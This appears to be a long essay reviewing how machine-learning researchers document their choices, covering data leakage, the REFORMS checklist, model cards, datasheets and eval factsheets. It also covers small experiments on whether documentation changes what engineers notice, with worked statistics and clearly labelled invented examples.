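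Sadeghi and colleagues emphasise the paradox that all eight participants distrusted leaderboard rankings yet used them as a rough guide, but their own figures only partly support this. They count only three participants who used leaderboards to narrow down the options, and one had never checked a ranking.

The three participants who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected comparisons with the top models. Those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. With one to three people per field, the interviews only suggest a difference between fields, but expecting these comparisons is the kind of disciplinary habit Bourdieu wanted researchers to examine. One participant's reviewers had asked why the work did not use a larger model, which an academic budget could not cover.

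An honest entry for many of these choices would be "A colleague recommended it, it was free, and I had used it before." This is less impressive than an argument about accuracy, but readers can tell from it that nobody compared the alternatives.

### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Some teams can't record their criteria at the start because they don't yet have any. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 15 months of work on a classifier meant to sort by theme over 60,000 proposals that citizens had sent to Brazil's national participation platform. They analysed 43 project records, including code, slides and meeting notes, and interviewed six people. They identified 95 requirements and criteria. The team had stated 38 of these (40%) in a meeting note or a task in its tracking system, and had written down none of the 17 criteria for the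 project's success.

The central decision was which themes to use. The team first used an algorithm to group the proposals. A list of categories then went from person to person until someone rejected it, saying "that's not at all what I want". The team eventually adapted a vocabulary that the federal administration already used. A former director of the body that requested the platform called this vocabulary "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". Interviewees variously explained that it was available, that it suited any agency, that managers knew it, and that it gave the themes an official source. Two of them gave different accounts of who had suggested it.

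Nobody set a minimum acceptable accuracy for the classifier. One interviewee had expected "a high hit rate" but acknowledged that the team had never defined one. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had checked whether the themes helped managers or citizens.

People could not describe a useful category in advance, though they could recognise a bad one when they saw it. This is a difficulty for Enni and Assent's method, because an expectation written on the first day would have been vague or wrong. Ferreira and colleagues propose that every experiment report include a field called "requirement revealed". A team could combine the two ideas by writing down its first expectation, then noting each result that changed it.

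The study's first author was an engineer on the team who also conducted the interviews and did most of the analysis. This gave the researchers unusual access, but interviewees may have softened their criticism in front of a colleague. The researchers had few records from the government side. The figure of 40% depends on how they divided the project into 95 items. The finding that an accuracy threshold was missing does not depend on that count, because team members confirmed it.

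### Adopting a ready-made model

Many researchers outside computer science use models that someone else trained. Lee (2022) wrote *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* for people who apply machine learning to the holdings of libraries, archives and museums. Lee had built Newspaper Navigator with the Library of Congress to extract pictures from 16 million historic newspaper pages. Users of the checklist report who trained the model, on what data, where to find out more about it, and whether they trained it further.

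They also answer "Was it necessary to use machine learning for this project?" and, if it was not, explain why they used it anyway. The model card template has no place to discuss the option of not using machine learning. The Brazilian team might have found the question useful, since the former director recalled outsiders treating AI as "almost a certificate that you are riding the wave".

An adopted model has limits that its developers may never have noticed. Microfilming darkened the faces of people of colour in old newspapers, sometimes beyond recognition. Lee found that an image model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures from the web, failed to match a photograph of the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois across four digitised pages. A historian who used the model to trace portraits in newspapers could undercount those of Black people, and would discover this only by testing the model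 on her own scans.

Lee refined the checklist on five existing projects, including Newspaper Navigator. These cases show that its questions bring out relevant facts, but not that answering them would have changed a project. Lee recommends consulting the checklist during design, before launch and after it.

The checklist has no questions about a model's version, its date or its settings. The model card template covers version and date, but the developer fills it in, and someone who uses a model through an online service needs her own record. The supplier may replace the model or withdraw it, and a small change in the instructions can alter the labels. If the historian switched to such a service, she might write:

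| Record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version | "The June release, under its full version name. I cannot download it, so nobody can repeat this work once the supplier withdraws it." |
| Dates | "I submitted all the articles between 3 and 9 September and kept every answer." |
| Settings | "Temperature 0, which limits random variation. I tried three wordings of the instructions and kept the one that found the most protest reports in the validation set. All three are in the appendix." |
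| Inherited limits | "The supplier does not disclose the training data, which may include histories of these protests. I checked 200 articles from the worst scans by hand." |
| Reason | "A colleague recommended it, and it found five more of the 50 protest reports than logistic regression did. I compared no other language model." |

The possible overlap with published histories is a form of leakage, which disclosure does not remove. The model might identify a famous protest from what historians have written about it, but miss an obscure one described in similar words. The historian could check for this by comparing the model's recall on protests that appear in the standard histories with its recall on those that do not.

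## The REFORMS checklist: recording checks on whether a result is valid

Leakage has inflated published results in many fields. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects 22 papers, from 17 fields, in which researchers reported errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected studies.

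The total has changed with each version. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) counted 329 studies in their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, including all 62 in one review of radiology. Their running list, on a Princeton University web page with the same title, includes only 16 of those 62, but by May 2024 it had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields, with 156 from a single review of legal research. Kapoor and Narayanan called their earlier totals a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The totals can't show how common leakage is, since a field is listed only after someone has found errors in it.

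### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed their data. They distinguish eight types. The examples from the newspaper study are invented.

| Type | What goes wrong | In the newspaper study |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers test the model on its own training data | The historian reports how well the classifier does on the 3,500 training articles |
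| Joint preprocessing | They fill gaps or multiply rare cases before they divide the data | She copies the scarce protest reports to balance the classes, then divides the articles |
| Joint feature selection | They use the test data to decide which inputs to keep | She picks the 500 most telling words from all 5,000 articles |
| Duplicates | The same item is in both sets | Two newspapers print one telegram |
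| Illegitimate features | An input gives the answer away | The model sees an archivist's tag, "unrest", which the unread articles lack |
| Temporal leakage | They predict the future with a model trained on later data than the test data | To forecast protests, she trains on 1912 and tests on 1908 |
| Dependent samples | Related cases are in both sets | One correspondent's reports on a single strike are in both |
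| Sampling bias | The test set leaves out cases that the claim covers | She drops every article on which her students disagreed |

Illegitimate features are hard to catch with a general rule. In one study, researchers predicted high blood pressure using features that included whether a patient took drugs for high blood pressure. Recognizing that problem takes knowledge of the subject, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to draw on their own expertise to justify the features they use.

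Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage because, like other leakage, it inflates scores through spurious correlations. Earlier writers did not, and one could object that no information leaks when a test set is too easy. Including it makes little difference to Kapoor and Narayanan's list, since sampling bias is the only problem listed in just one of the 41 entries, which covers three ecology papers.

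A small calculation with duplicates shows what leakage can do. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test rows are copies of training rows. A complex model has memorised the copies and gets all of them right, but it is right on only 70% of the new rows:

(0.70 × 800 + 1.00 × 200) / 1,000 = 0.76

The score of 76% is six points too high. Suppose that a simpler model can't memorise individual rows and is right on 73% of both new rows and copies. The researcher would report that the complex model wins by three points, although it loses by three on new data. Readers can calculate the complex model's true score, (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.70, only if they know about the 200 copies.

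### Four papers on civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan found this sort of reversal in political science. Researchers had long used logistic regression to explain past civil wars. More recently, some had begun predicting wars with complex models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Several reported near-perfect results.

Kapoor and Narayanan's search produced 124 papers. They kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four, which were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

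Three of the errors involved imputation, filling in missing values with estimates, which is common because country statistics have many gaps. One team had imputed the training and test data together, so values in one set depended on the other, and two other teams had wrongly reused an imputed dataset. If the imputation also uses data on whether a war broke out, the filled-in values may contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict. In the fourth paper, some of the inputs were proxies for civil war.

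Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the analyses. In three cases, the complex models did no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen outbreak of war a higher score than a randomly chosen case of peace, so random guessing gives 0.5. Leakage had helped the simple models too, but complex models fit spurious patterns more easily, as the model that memorised the copied rows did.

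If four of the 12 papers had been picked at random to contain errors, the chance of picking exactly the four that reported an advantage would be 1 in 495. Leakage probably produced that advantage, although reviewers may also look hardest at striking claims. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found any of the errors just by reading the papers. The re-analysis therefore could not check papers whose code was private, and we can't tell from it how many of them contain the same errors.

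Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without any significance test or estimate of uncertainty. Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate the risk with a paper that reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data containing only 11 outbreaks of war. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.95, so the model could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

As a remedy, Kapoor and Narayanan designed the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions. Researchers use it to argue that the test data stayed separate from the training data, that every model input is legitimate, and that the test data represent the population their claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan found that the sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four papers, but they already knew where to look. They warn that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may falsely reassure reviewers. They add that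 a precise wrong answer is easier to challenge than no answer.

### Nineteen authors and 32 items

The info sheet covers only leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan later helped write a broader checklist, *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), for any field that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Its 19 authors work in computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine. According to Princeton University's *REFORMS* page, they came together after a workshop on the reproducibility crisis, where most of them had been speakers or organisers.

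They started from the usual stages of a machine learning study and three existing checklists: one from the NeurIPS conference, one for prediction models in health (TRIPOD) and one for medical imaging (CLAIM). They met online to edit the items together, removed those that would apply to few studies, and separately marked any that were unclear. The "consensus" in the final title is thus an agreement among the authors, most of whom already shared a diagnosis of the problem. They do not report testing drafts on researchers new to machine learning, although they wrote a guideline for each item with such readers in mind.

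| Module | Items | What researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| Study goals | 3 | The population their claim is about, why they chose it, and why they used machine learning |
| Computational reproducibility | 5 | The exact data, code, hardware and software, with instructions and a script that regenerates the results |
| Data quality | 7 | Sources and annotation, the outcome and its definition, sample size, missing data, and why the data suit the task and represent the population |
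| Data preprocessing | 3 | Which cases they excluded and why, what they did with impossible values, and every transformation |
| Modelling | 6 | Every model they trained, why they chose these types, how they tested, tuned and selected them, and whether rival models had a fair chance |
| Data leakage | 3 | Why no test data influenced training, how they handled duplicates and related cases, and why each input is legitimate |
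| Metrics and uncertainty | 3 | Their measures and why these suit the task, margins of error, and any statistical tests |
| Generalisability and limitations | 2 | Evidence that the findings hold elsewhere, and contexts where they should not hold |

In *REFORMS checklist template*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues tell researchers to answer each item with the page or section where they reported the information, or to justify leaving the item blank. A researcher could therefore complete the form with 32 page numbers, but twelve of the items call for a justification, motivation or rationale, which the cited page should contain.

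The modelling items cover information that the model card lacks. Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to explain why they chose a type of model and to describe every model they trained during the study, including those they dropped. But their guidelines require little justification for the choice. One of the two examples of an acceptable answer is that the method is standard in the field, which Bourdieu would have thought needed further inquiry.

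### Answers that give a reason

Princeton University's *Checklist for reporting ML-based science* is a sample that the checklist's designers filled in to show how the form works. It covers a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined racial bias in a commercial algorithm. Health systems use such algorithms to identify patients for extra care.

The entry on metrics is a good example of how to give a reason for a choice. Obermeyer and colleagues compared models by the share of Black patients among those at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk. They chose that threshold because only 3% of patients go directly into the high-risk programme. A reader can check this reason against the programme's rules, and can see that accuracy over all patients would have been a less useful measure because most patients are far from the cut-off.

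On leakage, the historian could write "duplicates removed" and give a page number. A fuller answer might be, "I matched telegrams by their first 20 words and kept each group in one set. Editors sometimes rewrote the opening, so I compared 100 test articles with the training set by hand and found two more copies." Here she explains how the check could fail and roughly how often it did. A reader can estimate the effect of this small leak, two articles in 100, with the same arithmetic as for the 200 copied rows.

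The items on uncertainty would force her to do some sums. Her classifier found 80 of 100 protest reports, and the standard error of that recall is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

so the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. That may be good enough for a total. But she wants to plot protests by year, and 100 reports spread over 15 years leave about seven for each, which makes recall in any single year uncertain by roughly 30 percentage points either way. If the line dips in 1909, she can't tell from her test whether there were fewer protests or the classifier missed more of them.

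She would also have to reconsider the language model that found five more of the 50 protest reports in her validation set. The evidence for its advantage is strongest if it found everything that logistic regression found, plus those five. If the two models were equally good, the probability that all five differences would favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. If each model found some reports that the other missed, the evidence is weaker. Kapoor and colleagues advise against relying on significance tests alone, but even by this rough test, the historian had barely established the advantage of the model she rejected.

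### Where the findings should hold

Kapoor and colleagues observe that external validity depends on what a researcher claims. If the historian claims that protests became more frequent, she has to ask whether the same happened outside her twelve newspapers. If she offers her trained classifier to colleagues, it has to work on their newspapers. If she recommends her method of training logistic regression on a few thousand labelled articles, that method may succeed in another country even though her own classifier would be useless there because its weights are for words in one language. A single test on a thirteenth newspaper would provide evidence mainly about the second claim.

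Researchers can support such claims with new data or by arguing that two settings are similar. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good new data. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the United States and confirmed the result.

The last item covers contexts where the authors do not expect their findings to hold. Kapoor and colleagues think authors are in the best position to know these contexts, and that naming them discourages hype. Naming them also gives critics a specific claim to test. The historian might write that she does not trust her classifier on illustrated weeklies, where a six-word caption often replaces an article. In the Princeton University sample, the designers had to mark this item "Not reported".

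They did the same for seven other items. Obermeyer and colleagues had not said whether they excluded any patients, how they handled corrupt records, how much data was missing or why they chose their type of model. Yet the manufacturer's much larger analysis agreed with theirs, so a study can be right even if it leaves a quarter of the checklist blank.

### When the label measures something else

The same study shows why construct validity needs separate treatment. The commercial algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and hospitals treated the prediction as a sign of how much care the patient needed. Two women might have the same four chronic illnesses, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work, sees a doctor twice, and costs $4,000. An algorithm that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the second woman as healthier.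 Its developers could have separated their data flawlessly and reported every margin of error and still had this problem, because it comes from using cost to stand for need. It does most harm to groups with poorer access to care.

Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained models on three labels: total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The third is closer to health but may share some of the weakness of cost. In a hypothetical entry, the designers of the sample describe it as the number of conditions for which a patient used health care. By that measure, the woman who can't get to a clinic would again look healthier than she is.

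In the 2023 preprint, Kapoor and colleagues explain that an outcome variable usually stands in for something unobservable, as a grade average does for academic performance, and that authors should note any way the two might not match. But the template's item and its guideline cover only the variable's definition and descriptive statistics. Even though the study in the completed sample was about the choice of label, the entry lists the three labels without discussing how well any of them represents a patient's need.

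A researcher who read only the form could easily miss the question. For the commercial algorithm, a fuller entry might read: "We predict cost because insurers record it for everyone. Patients who struggle to reach a doctor cost less than their illness would suggest. Before anyone uses the score to allocate care, we will compare the scores of Black and White patients with the same number of chronic conditions." The comparison could show that cost should not be used as the label, which no leakage check would reveal.

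### Documenting the test itself

So far the researcher has documented a study that includes a test. Many researchers instead take over a benchmark, a shared set of tasks for comparing models, and inherit whatever its makers assumed. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, complain that two benchmarks can both claim to measure "reasoning" and do so in incompatible ways. The five researchers, at Meta, propose 27 questions for the people who create an evaluation. Some answers are mandatory and others recommended. Applied to the historian's test set, they might produce entries like these:

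| Dimension | What the authors document | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Who made the evaluation, when and for what purpose | "I made it to support a claim about history, not to rank products." |
| Scope | Which abilities or properties it measures | "Finding protest reports in print. It does not measure whether a protest took place." |
| Structure | Where the data and reference answers come from, their size, and whether they change | "1,000 articles from 12 dailies, labelled by two students. The set is fixed." |
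| Method | Who or what judges the output, and how | "A program compares each answer with the agreed label." |
| Alignment | Reliability, validity and robustness | "Kappa was 0.56. A language model may have read histories of these protests." |

The purpose matters because a test that suits one purpose may not suit another. Bordes and colleagues distinguish tests for developing a model, for choosing between models, for deciding whether one is ready for use, and for research. Suppose two classifiers both miss every strike that didn't include a march. The historian can still use her test to choose the one that is better at finding the remaining protests, but she can't use it to support a claim about how many protests there were.

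Construct validity is listed separately under "alignment", next to contamination, the form of leakage in which test material turns up in a model's training data. Publishing a fixed test set lets anyone repeat the test and compare results over the years, but developers may train on it, deliberately or not. Keeping the test set private prevents this but also stops outsiders from inspecting the questions.

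Bordes and colleagues completed factsheets for the well-known benchmarks ImageNet, HumanEval (which tests the code a model writes by running it) and MT-Bench (which uses a language model as the judge). The factsheet's questions evidently suit quite different tests. But like the datasheet for the face photographs, these factsheets came too late to influence the benchmarks.

### Checking the answers

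A researcher who states that she divided her data before processing it may be lying, or she may believe it and be wrong because of one misplaced line of code. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that REFORMS, though more comprehensive than the NeurIPS checklist, would be no harder to complete for someone who had fabricated results. This is true, but Kapoor and colleagues wrote the checklist to prevent common mistakes, and fraud calls for other measures. Honest errors are a bigger problem for their checklist, because the completed form looks the same whether or not the check worked.

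Statements about data sharing can be unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had declared that they would share their data on request. The study's researchers asked for the data and failed to get it for 1,669 papers (93%). Verifying results is also slow. Two editors of a special journal issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers from their code and data, and succeeded with seven.

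Software may reduce that work. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors declare which results their code should reproduce. An AI agent then compares the code with the paper and runs the code where it can. In one illustration, the authors state that a script will reproduce a table to within 0.001. The agent finds a discrepancy and drafts a request for clarification, which a human reviewer must approve. Testing declarations this way would help most with the checklist items on code, and perhaps with those on leakage, but running the historian's code can't settle whether a strike without a march is a protest.

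Judging the written answers is difficult too. *Machine learning models including patient-reported outcome data in oncology* used a comparable medical checklist, MI-CLAIM, and cautions that it measures the quality of reporting, not of modelling. It also reports that it was particularly hard to decide objectively whether a paper clearly discussed its model's reliability and robustness. Items that ask for reasons are prone to this problem, because two referees will agree more readily on whether a paper includes a confidence interval than on whether its argument for external validity is good.

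Kapoor and colleagues make modest claims for their checklist. They do not require strict adherence, and they let authors and referees decide which items are relevant. They call the template a beta version and doubt that any single document could teach a newcomer everything. They also expect the template to be less useful where a result is easy to verify directly, as when a laboratory can test a new drug's properties. The final version, *REFORMS* (2024), published in *Science Advances*, replaced "reporting standards" in the title with "recommendations".

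The EQUATOR Network lists *REFORMS* in its large database of guidelines for health research, and *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a guideline for using language models in health economics, includes it in a survey of existing checklists. These listings make the checklist easier to find, but they don't show how many researchers fill it in.

Reviews of published studies give some idea of what researchers leave out when they choose what to report. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* found that every study it covered gave a rationale for its algorithm and 98% reported performance measures. But 69% did not report known problems with the data, 93% did not discuss the costs or consequences of errors, and none described how to detect a later shift in the data. The researchers were much better at describing what they had done than at recording what might count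 against it. A form with required answers could help most with these omissions.

Evidence that checklists help comes from older ones. The review *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults* found that studies that followed TRIPOD scored better than the rest, but careful researchers may be more likely both to follow a checklist and to do good work. Kapoor and colleagues point to NeurIPS, where about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data. The share rose above 75% in 2019, after the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including them. Other changes that year may have contributed, and including code and data is easier than finding leakage in one's own work. Kapoor and colleagues did not test whether researchers who complete REFORMS make fewer errors than those who don't.

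## Twenty-three engineers and a datasheet: does documentation change what people notice?

People who promote documentation hope that it will help readers notice problems they would otherwise miss, make writers think harder about their choices, and improve the research itself. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for another. For example, a reader can spot a fault in data collected ten years ago, and a writer can think carefully about a model and still train the same one.

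Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, compared 37 proposed forms of documentation with 22 papers that have evidence about their use. One of the main benefits claimed in the proposals was that documentation would encourage ethical deliberation. In practice, people often had little time or reward for writing it, and some who had a concern could not act on it.

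### A face-recognition system for a jewellery chain

In her doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Karen Boyd (not the Boyd who designed QUINTA) tested how documentation affects readers. She published the experiment as an article in 2021.

Boyd asked 23 people to plan a face-recognition system for a national chain of jewellery shops. The company wanted software that would find faces in its shops, then identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received this description and 171 photographs, which she had deliberately skewed so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. She randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. She based it on the photographs' real documentation but changed some details so that nobody could find the original online.

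Boyd calls the participants engineers, although eight were students. They worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes and said aloud what they were thinking. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending by asking whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. This order let her separate people who raised an issue unprompted from those who raised one only when asked.

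Boyd studied ethical sensitivity, which she divides into recognition, particularisation and judgement. Recognition is noticing that a technical task has an ethical side. Particularisation is working out the details of the problem, such as whom it affects, what causes it and what the options are. Judgement is choosing a course of action and carrying it out.

### Who raised an issue, and when

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
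|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Seven of 11 is 64%, and four of 12 is 33%. Boyd gives the counts without a significance test. Fisher's exact test, calculated here from her counts, gives the probability of a result at least this unlikely if the datasheet made no difference. In that case, the same 11 people would have spoken up in either group, and the random draw merely decided how many of them got a datasheet. The probability that it was exactly seven is

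C(11, 7) × C(12, 4) / C(23, 11) = 330 × 495 / 1,352,078 = 0.12

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The chance of eight or more adds 0.03, and the equally unlikely results in the other direction, three or fewer, add 0.07. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.22. Chance alone would produce a result like this more than one time in five.

The experiment is too small to distinguish a useless datasheet from a very useful one. A 95% confidence interval for the difference (by Newcombe's method) runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the group without datasheets to 59 points in favour of the group with them. If the true rates were 64% and 33%, Boyd would have needed about 40 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

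The bottom half of the table shows that every engineer without a datasheet had raised an ethical issue by the end of the interview. They evidently knew enough to see one, and needed no more than one question to mention it. Boyd considers whether both groups noticed problems equally often, but people without a datasheet didn't think such problems were part of the task. She argues that a datasheet that makes these problems seem relevant would still serve its purpose. In that case, it would change what people think they are supposed to talk about more than what they can see.

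In the dissertation's abstract, Boyd writes that engineers with datasheets noticed issues "earlier and more frequently". "Earlier" can only refer to the stages in the table. She timed the sessions but didn't report the time to first recognition, because she often couldn't tell when recognition had begun. She counted calling face recognition "scary" as recognition, but not mentioning a troubling use of it without objecting. She labelled the recordings herself and mentions no second coder, so there is no measure of whether another person would have labelled them the same way. The main count is more reliable than the timings, because she reports that everyone who made an ambiguous remark later raised an issue clearly and unprompted.

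The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, and the task combined race, cameras and suspected thieves. Boyd acknowledges that participants may have been thinking about race and policing more than usual. At another time, or with data about crop yields, fewer people in either group might have spoken up, and the gap between the groups could have been larger or smaller.

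### How readers used the datasheet

Ten of the 11 engineers who received the datasheet read at least part of it, although nobody told them to. The one who didn't was the only participant who never raised an issue. Three people remarked on its length and closed it, then reopened it when they had a question about the photographs.

Of the seven who raised an issue unprompted, only four first did so while reading the datasheet, two while reading the company's description, and one while looking at the photographs. The datasheet also stated two of the problems outright. It said that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly male and white, and that the people in the photographs had not necessarily consented. So Boyd was partly testing whether readers repeat what a candid author has told them.

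Some readers drew conclusions that the datasheet didn't state. One read that the photographs were a random selection from a photo-sharing site and concluded that the site's users would determine who appeared in them. Boyd counted six times when the datasheet prompted someone to raise an issue, and in three of them the person was reading a technical answer like this one. That supports Bender and Friedman's hope that a plain description of a dataset can prompt ethical reasoning even when no ethical question is asked.

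During particularisation, most readers kept the datasheet open and questioned its claims. One participant spent over nine minutes on this, the longest of anyone. After reading that every picture contained at least one face, this participant asked how the creators knew. If the creators had used an existing detection program, the collection would include only faces that such programs already find easily. The same participant learned that the photographs were on GitHub, which keeps old versions of files, and realised that anyone with the old link could still see a picture that someone had asked to have removed.

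This participant also found the datasheet reassuring, reasoning that its existence might mean people had already discussed the concerns. A less careful reader could have accepted that reassurance and looked no further.

Another engineer joked through most of the document, saying "do I care?" about whether anyone could identify the people in the pictures. Then the engineer read that nobody had analysed the data's impact on those people, and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." The datasheet probably would not have had this effect if its author had left the question about impact blank or written something reassuring.

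Engineers could think hard about the problem without a datasheet. Only three of those without one particularised aloud, but two of them spent more than seven and a half minutes on it, about twice the average. They drew on what they knew about shops, thieves and earlier failures of face recognition.

On judgement, four engineers considered looking for a different set of photographs, and all four had datasheets. On its own, that difference would be statistically significant at the usual threshold (p is about 0.04, calculated in the same way). But Boyd picked it out after looking at many proposals, and others came more often from engineers without datasheets. Six engineers wanted a human to check the system's decisions, four of whom had no datasheet. One of those four also considered stopping the project altogether, which is more drastic than replacing the photographs.

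Noticing the skew in the photographs was not enough to determine how to correct it. Some engineers wanted the faces to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from every group, and one wanted them to match the population of criminals. Two wanted whatever mixture would give similar accuracy across groups. Choosing among these targets is a choice moment, and the engineers could not settle it from the datasheet. Nobody trained a model, so the experiment shows only what people said they would do.

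### Prompting people to write

Boyd's engineers read a datasheet that she had written, but the central claim for reflexive documentation is about the person who writes it. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that claim in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. They built DocML, an extension for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code, and first described it in a 2022 preprint. A panel beside the code shows the sections of a model card. When a user points at a heading, a short explanation of what belongs there appears, and some headings link to good examples. DocML also warns users who try to export a card with empty sections, and lets them link each section to the code it describes.

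Sixteen people who had built and shared models took part in the experiment, eight with DocML and eight without. All of them learned about model cards beforehand. Each received a notebook with a short, flawed card and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. The first was to choose between two models and complete the card. The second was to build another model on the same data and update the card.

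Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. Two of the three noted that the model used race and ethnicity. The third also described how the model might affect two groups of people. Bhat and colleagues had hoped for a difference in this direction, but Fisher's test, again calculated here, gives a p-value of 0.20. A technical fault also kept one of the three from opening DocML until the end of the second task. If that person counts as having worked without the tool, the result becomes two of seven against one of nine.

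Bhat and colleagues did not score how complete the finished cards were. People with DocML tended to add fewer new sections than people without it, but more of what they added concerned the model's purpose and context, while the group without DocML wrote mainly about performance. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups. The researchers had planted three contradictions between each card and its code, or 24 per group. People without DocML corrected ten, and people with it corrected nine.

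The researchers also conclude that DocML led people to spend more time considering a model's context and impact. They base this on video recordings in which six of the eight users read the explanations of the sections, but they don't report how long anyone spent. Reading an explanation is some evidence of attention, though people also look at a panel because it is unfamiliar. Bhat and colleagues caution that they could not properly study the effect of reminders in a laboratory, where everyone had just heard about model cards. They also report no case of the kind of change that would make the writing reflexive, such as someone writing that a model used race and then deciding to leave race out.

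Arzberger and colleagues' 2026 study of annotators is newer evidence that writing can change a judgement, but it had no comparison group.

### Fourteen people fill in the form

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 scientists, engineers and managers to answer the datasheet questions about their own data. The participants worked on four teams at one large technology company. In the summer of 2020, they received all 51 questions in a 15-page document, along with a good example. The researchers interviewed them before and after.

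They expected participants to see a link between the questions and responsible AI, the practice of building systems with attention to fairness, safety and privacy. Most did not see it until an interviewer prompted them, sometimes more than once. Even a participant who had trained to be a team's contact for responsible AI mentioned it only after a prompt and a list of other benefits.

Participants had the most difficulty with questions that asked them to imagine harm. When asked whether there were tasks the data should not be used for, five answered with some version of "no", and others cited only company policy or regulations. One participant called a question about features of the data that might lead to unfair treatment "too broad", and another replied that they "cannot predict the future". A third objected to any speculation about the data's impact on people, because anyone could abuse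 any data, and thought the document should list approved uses instead.

Heger and colleagues attribute this to the difference between whether people can use a dataset and whether they should. At work, participants needed to know whether privacy rules permitted a use, and they read the form with that in mind. The objection about speculation has some force, because a creator who lists every conceivable abuse produces a long and useless answer. But the historian who counts protests doesn't have to predict the future to know that her twelve city dailies contain little about villages.

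The exercise prompted some participants to reflect. One called it "thought provoking" and began applying the questions to other datasets, and another liked the idea of colleagues thinking about such things even if they could not answer. These are self-reports, made to researchers who had just asked the participants to spend hours on a form, but they are the most direct evidence in the interviews that answering datasheet questions can prompt a writer to think beyond the form.

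Most participants put in little effort. They tended to answer the first part of a question and skip the request for details, and only one of them asked a colleague when they didn't know something. One participant said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." One of the 11 datasheets the researchers analysed had consistently detailed answers.

That figure limits what we can learn about ordinary work from Boyd's experiment. Her readers had a full and frank datasheet, and Heger and colleagues point out that research on readers assumes such documents exist. An engineer who opened one of the other ten might find "yes" where an explanation should be, and learn nothing that would make them uneasy.

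Heger and colleagues say their study is not an evaluation of datasheets, and it would be unfair to treat it as one. They left out the advice on when to answer each question, did not adapt the questions to each team, and studied datasets that already existed. Ten of the 14 chose data that arrive continuously, although datasheets are meant for fixed collections. People who saw the questions before collecting data might have found them more useful.

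### Assumptions that nobody writes down

A form can also fail because the people filling it in don't know what to write. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who develop, manage or study machine learning systems about how they recognise assumptions and what they do with them.

Many participants treated assumptions as fixed starting points outside their work. One developer's most basic assumption was that numbers can model human behaviour; without it, there would be no work to do. Others found assumptions within the work, in decisions about data or models. One scientist described treating an empty field in a dataset as just empty. But if a clinic leaves a field blank whenever a patient refuses a test, the blank can indicate a refusal.

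People usually looked for an assumption only after something surprising happened. A technical lead explained that the team took some things for granted until a model did much better than expected, and then checked for leakage. This habit catches dramatic errors, but it would miss a leak that raised a score from 70% to 76%, because 76% would not seem suspicious.

When people did record an assumption, they put it in a change log, a list of requirements or a tracking program, often without a reason. Another technical lead described shortening assumptions into clear statements and then forgetting what they meant. Readers were no more diligent. A data scientist went straight to a language model's technical documents and test results, and treated its safety reports as "terms and conditions".

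A form can even make a harmful system look acceptable. In one designer's experience, a risk questionnaire for state organisations required teams to describe how they would reduce each risk. Colleagues complained that teams could propose a horrific system and satisfy the form by writing that they would deal with the risks.

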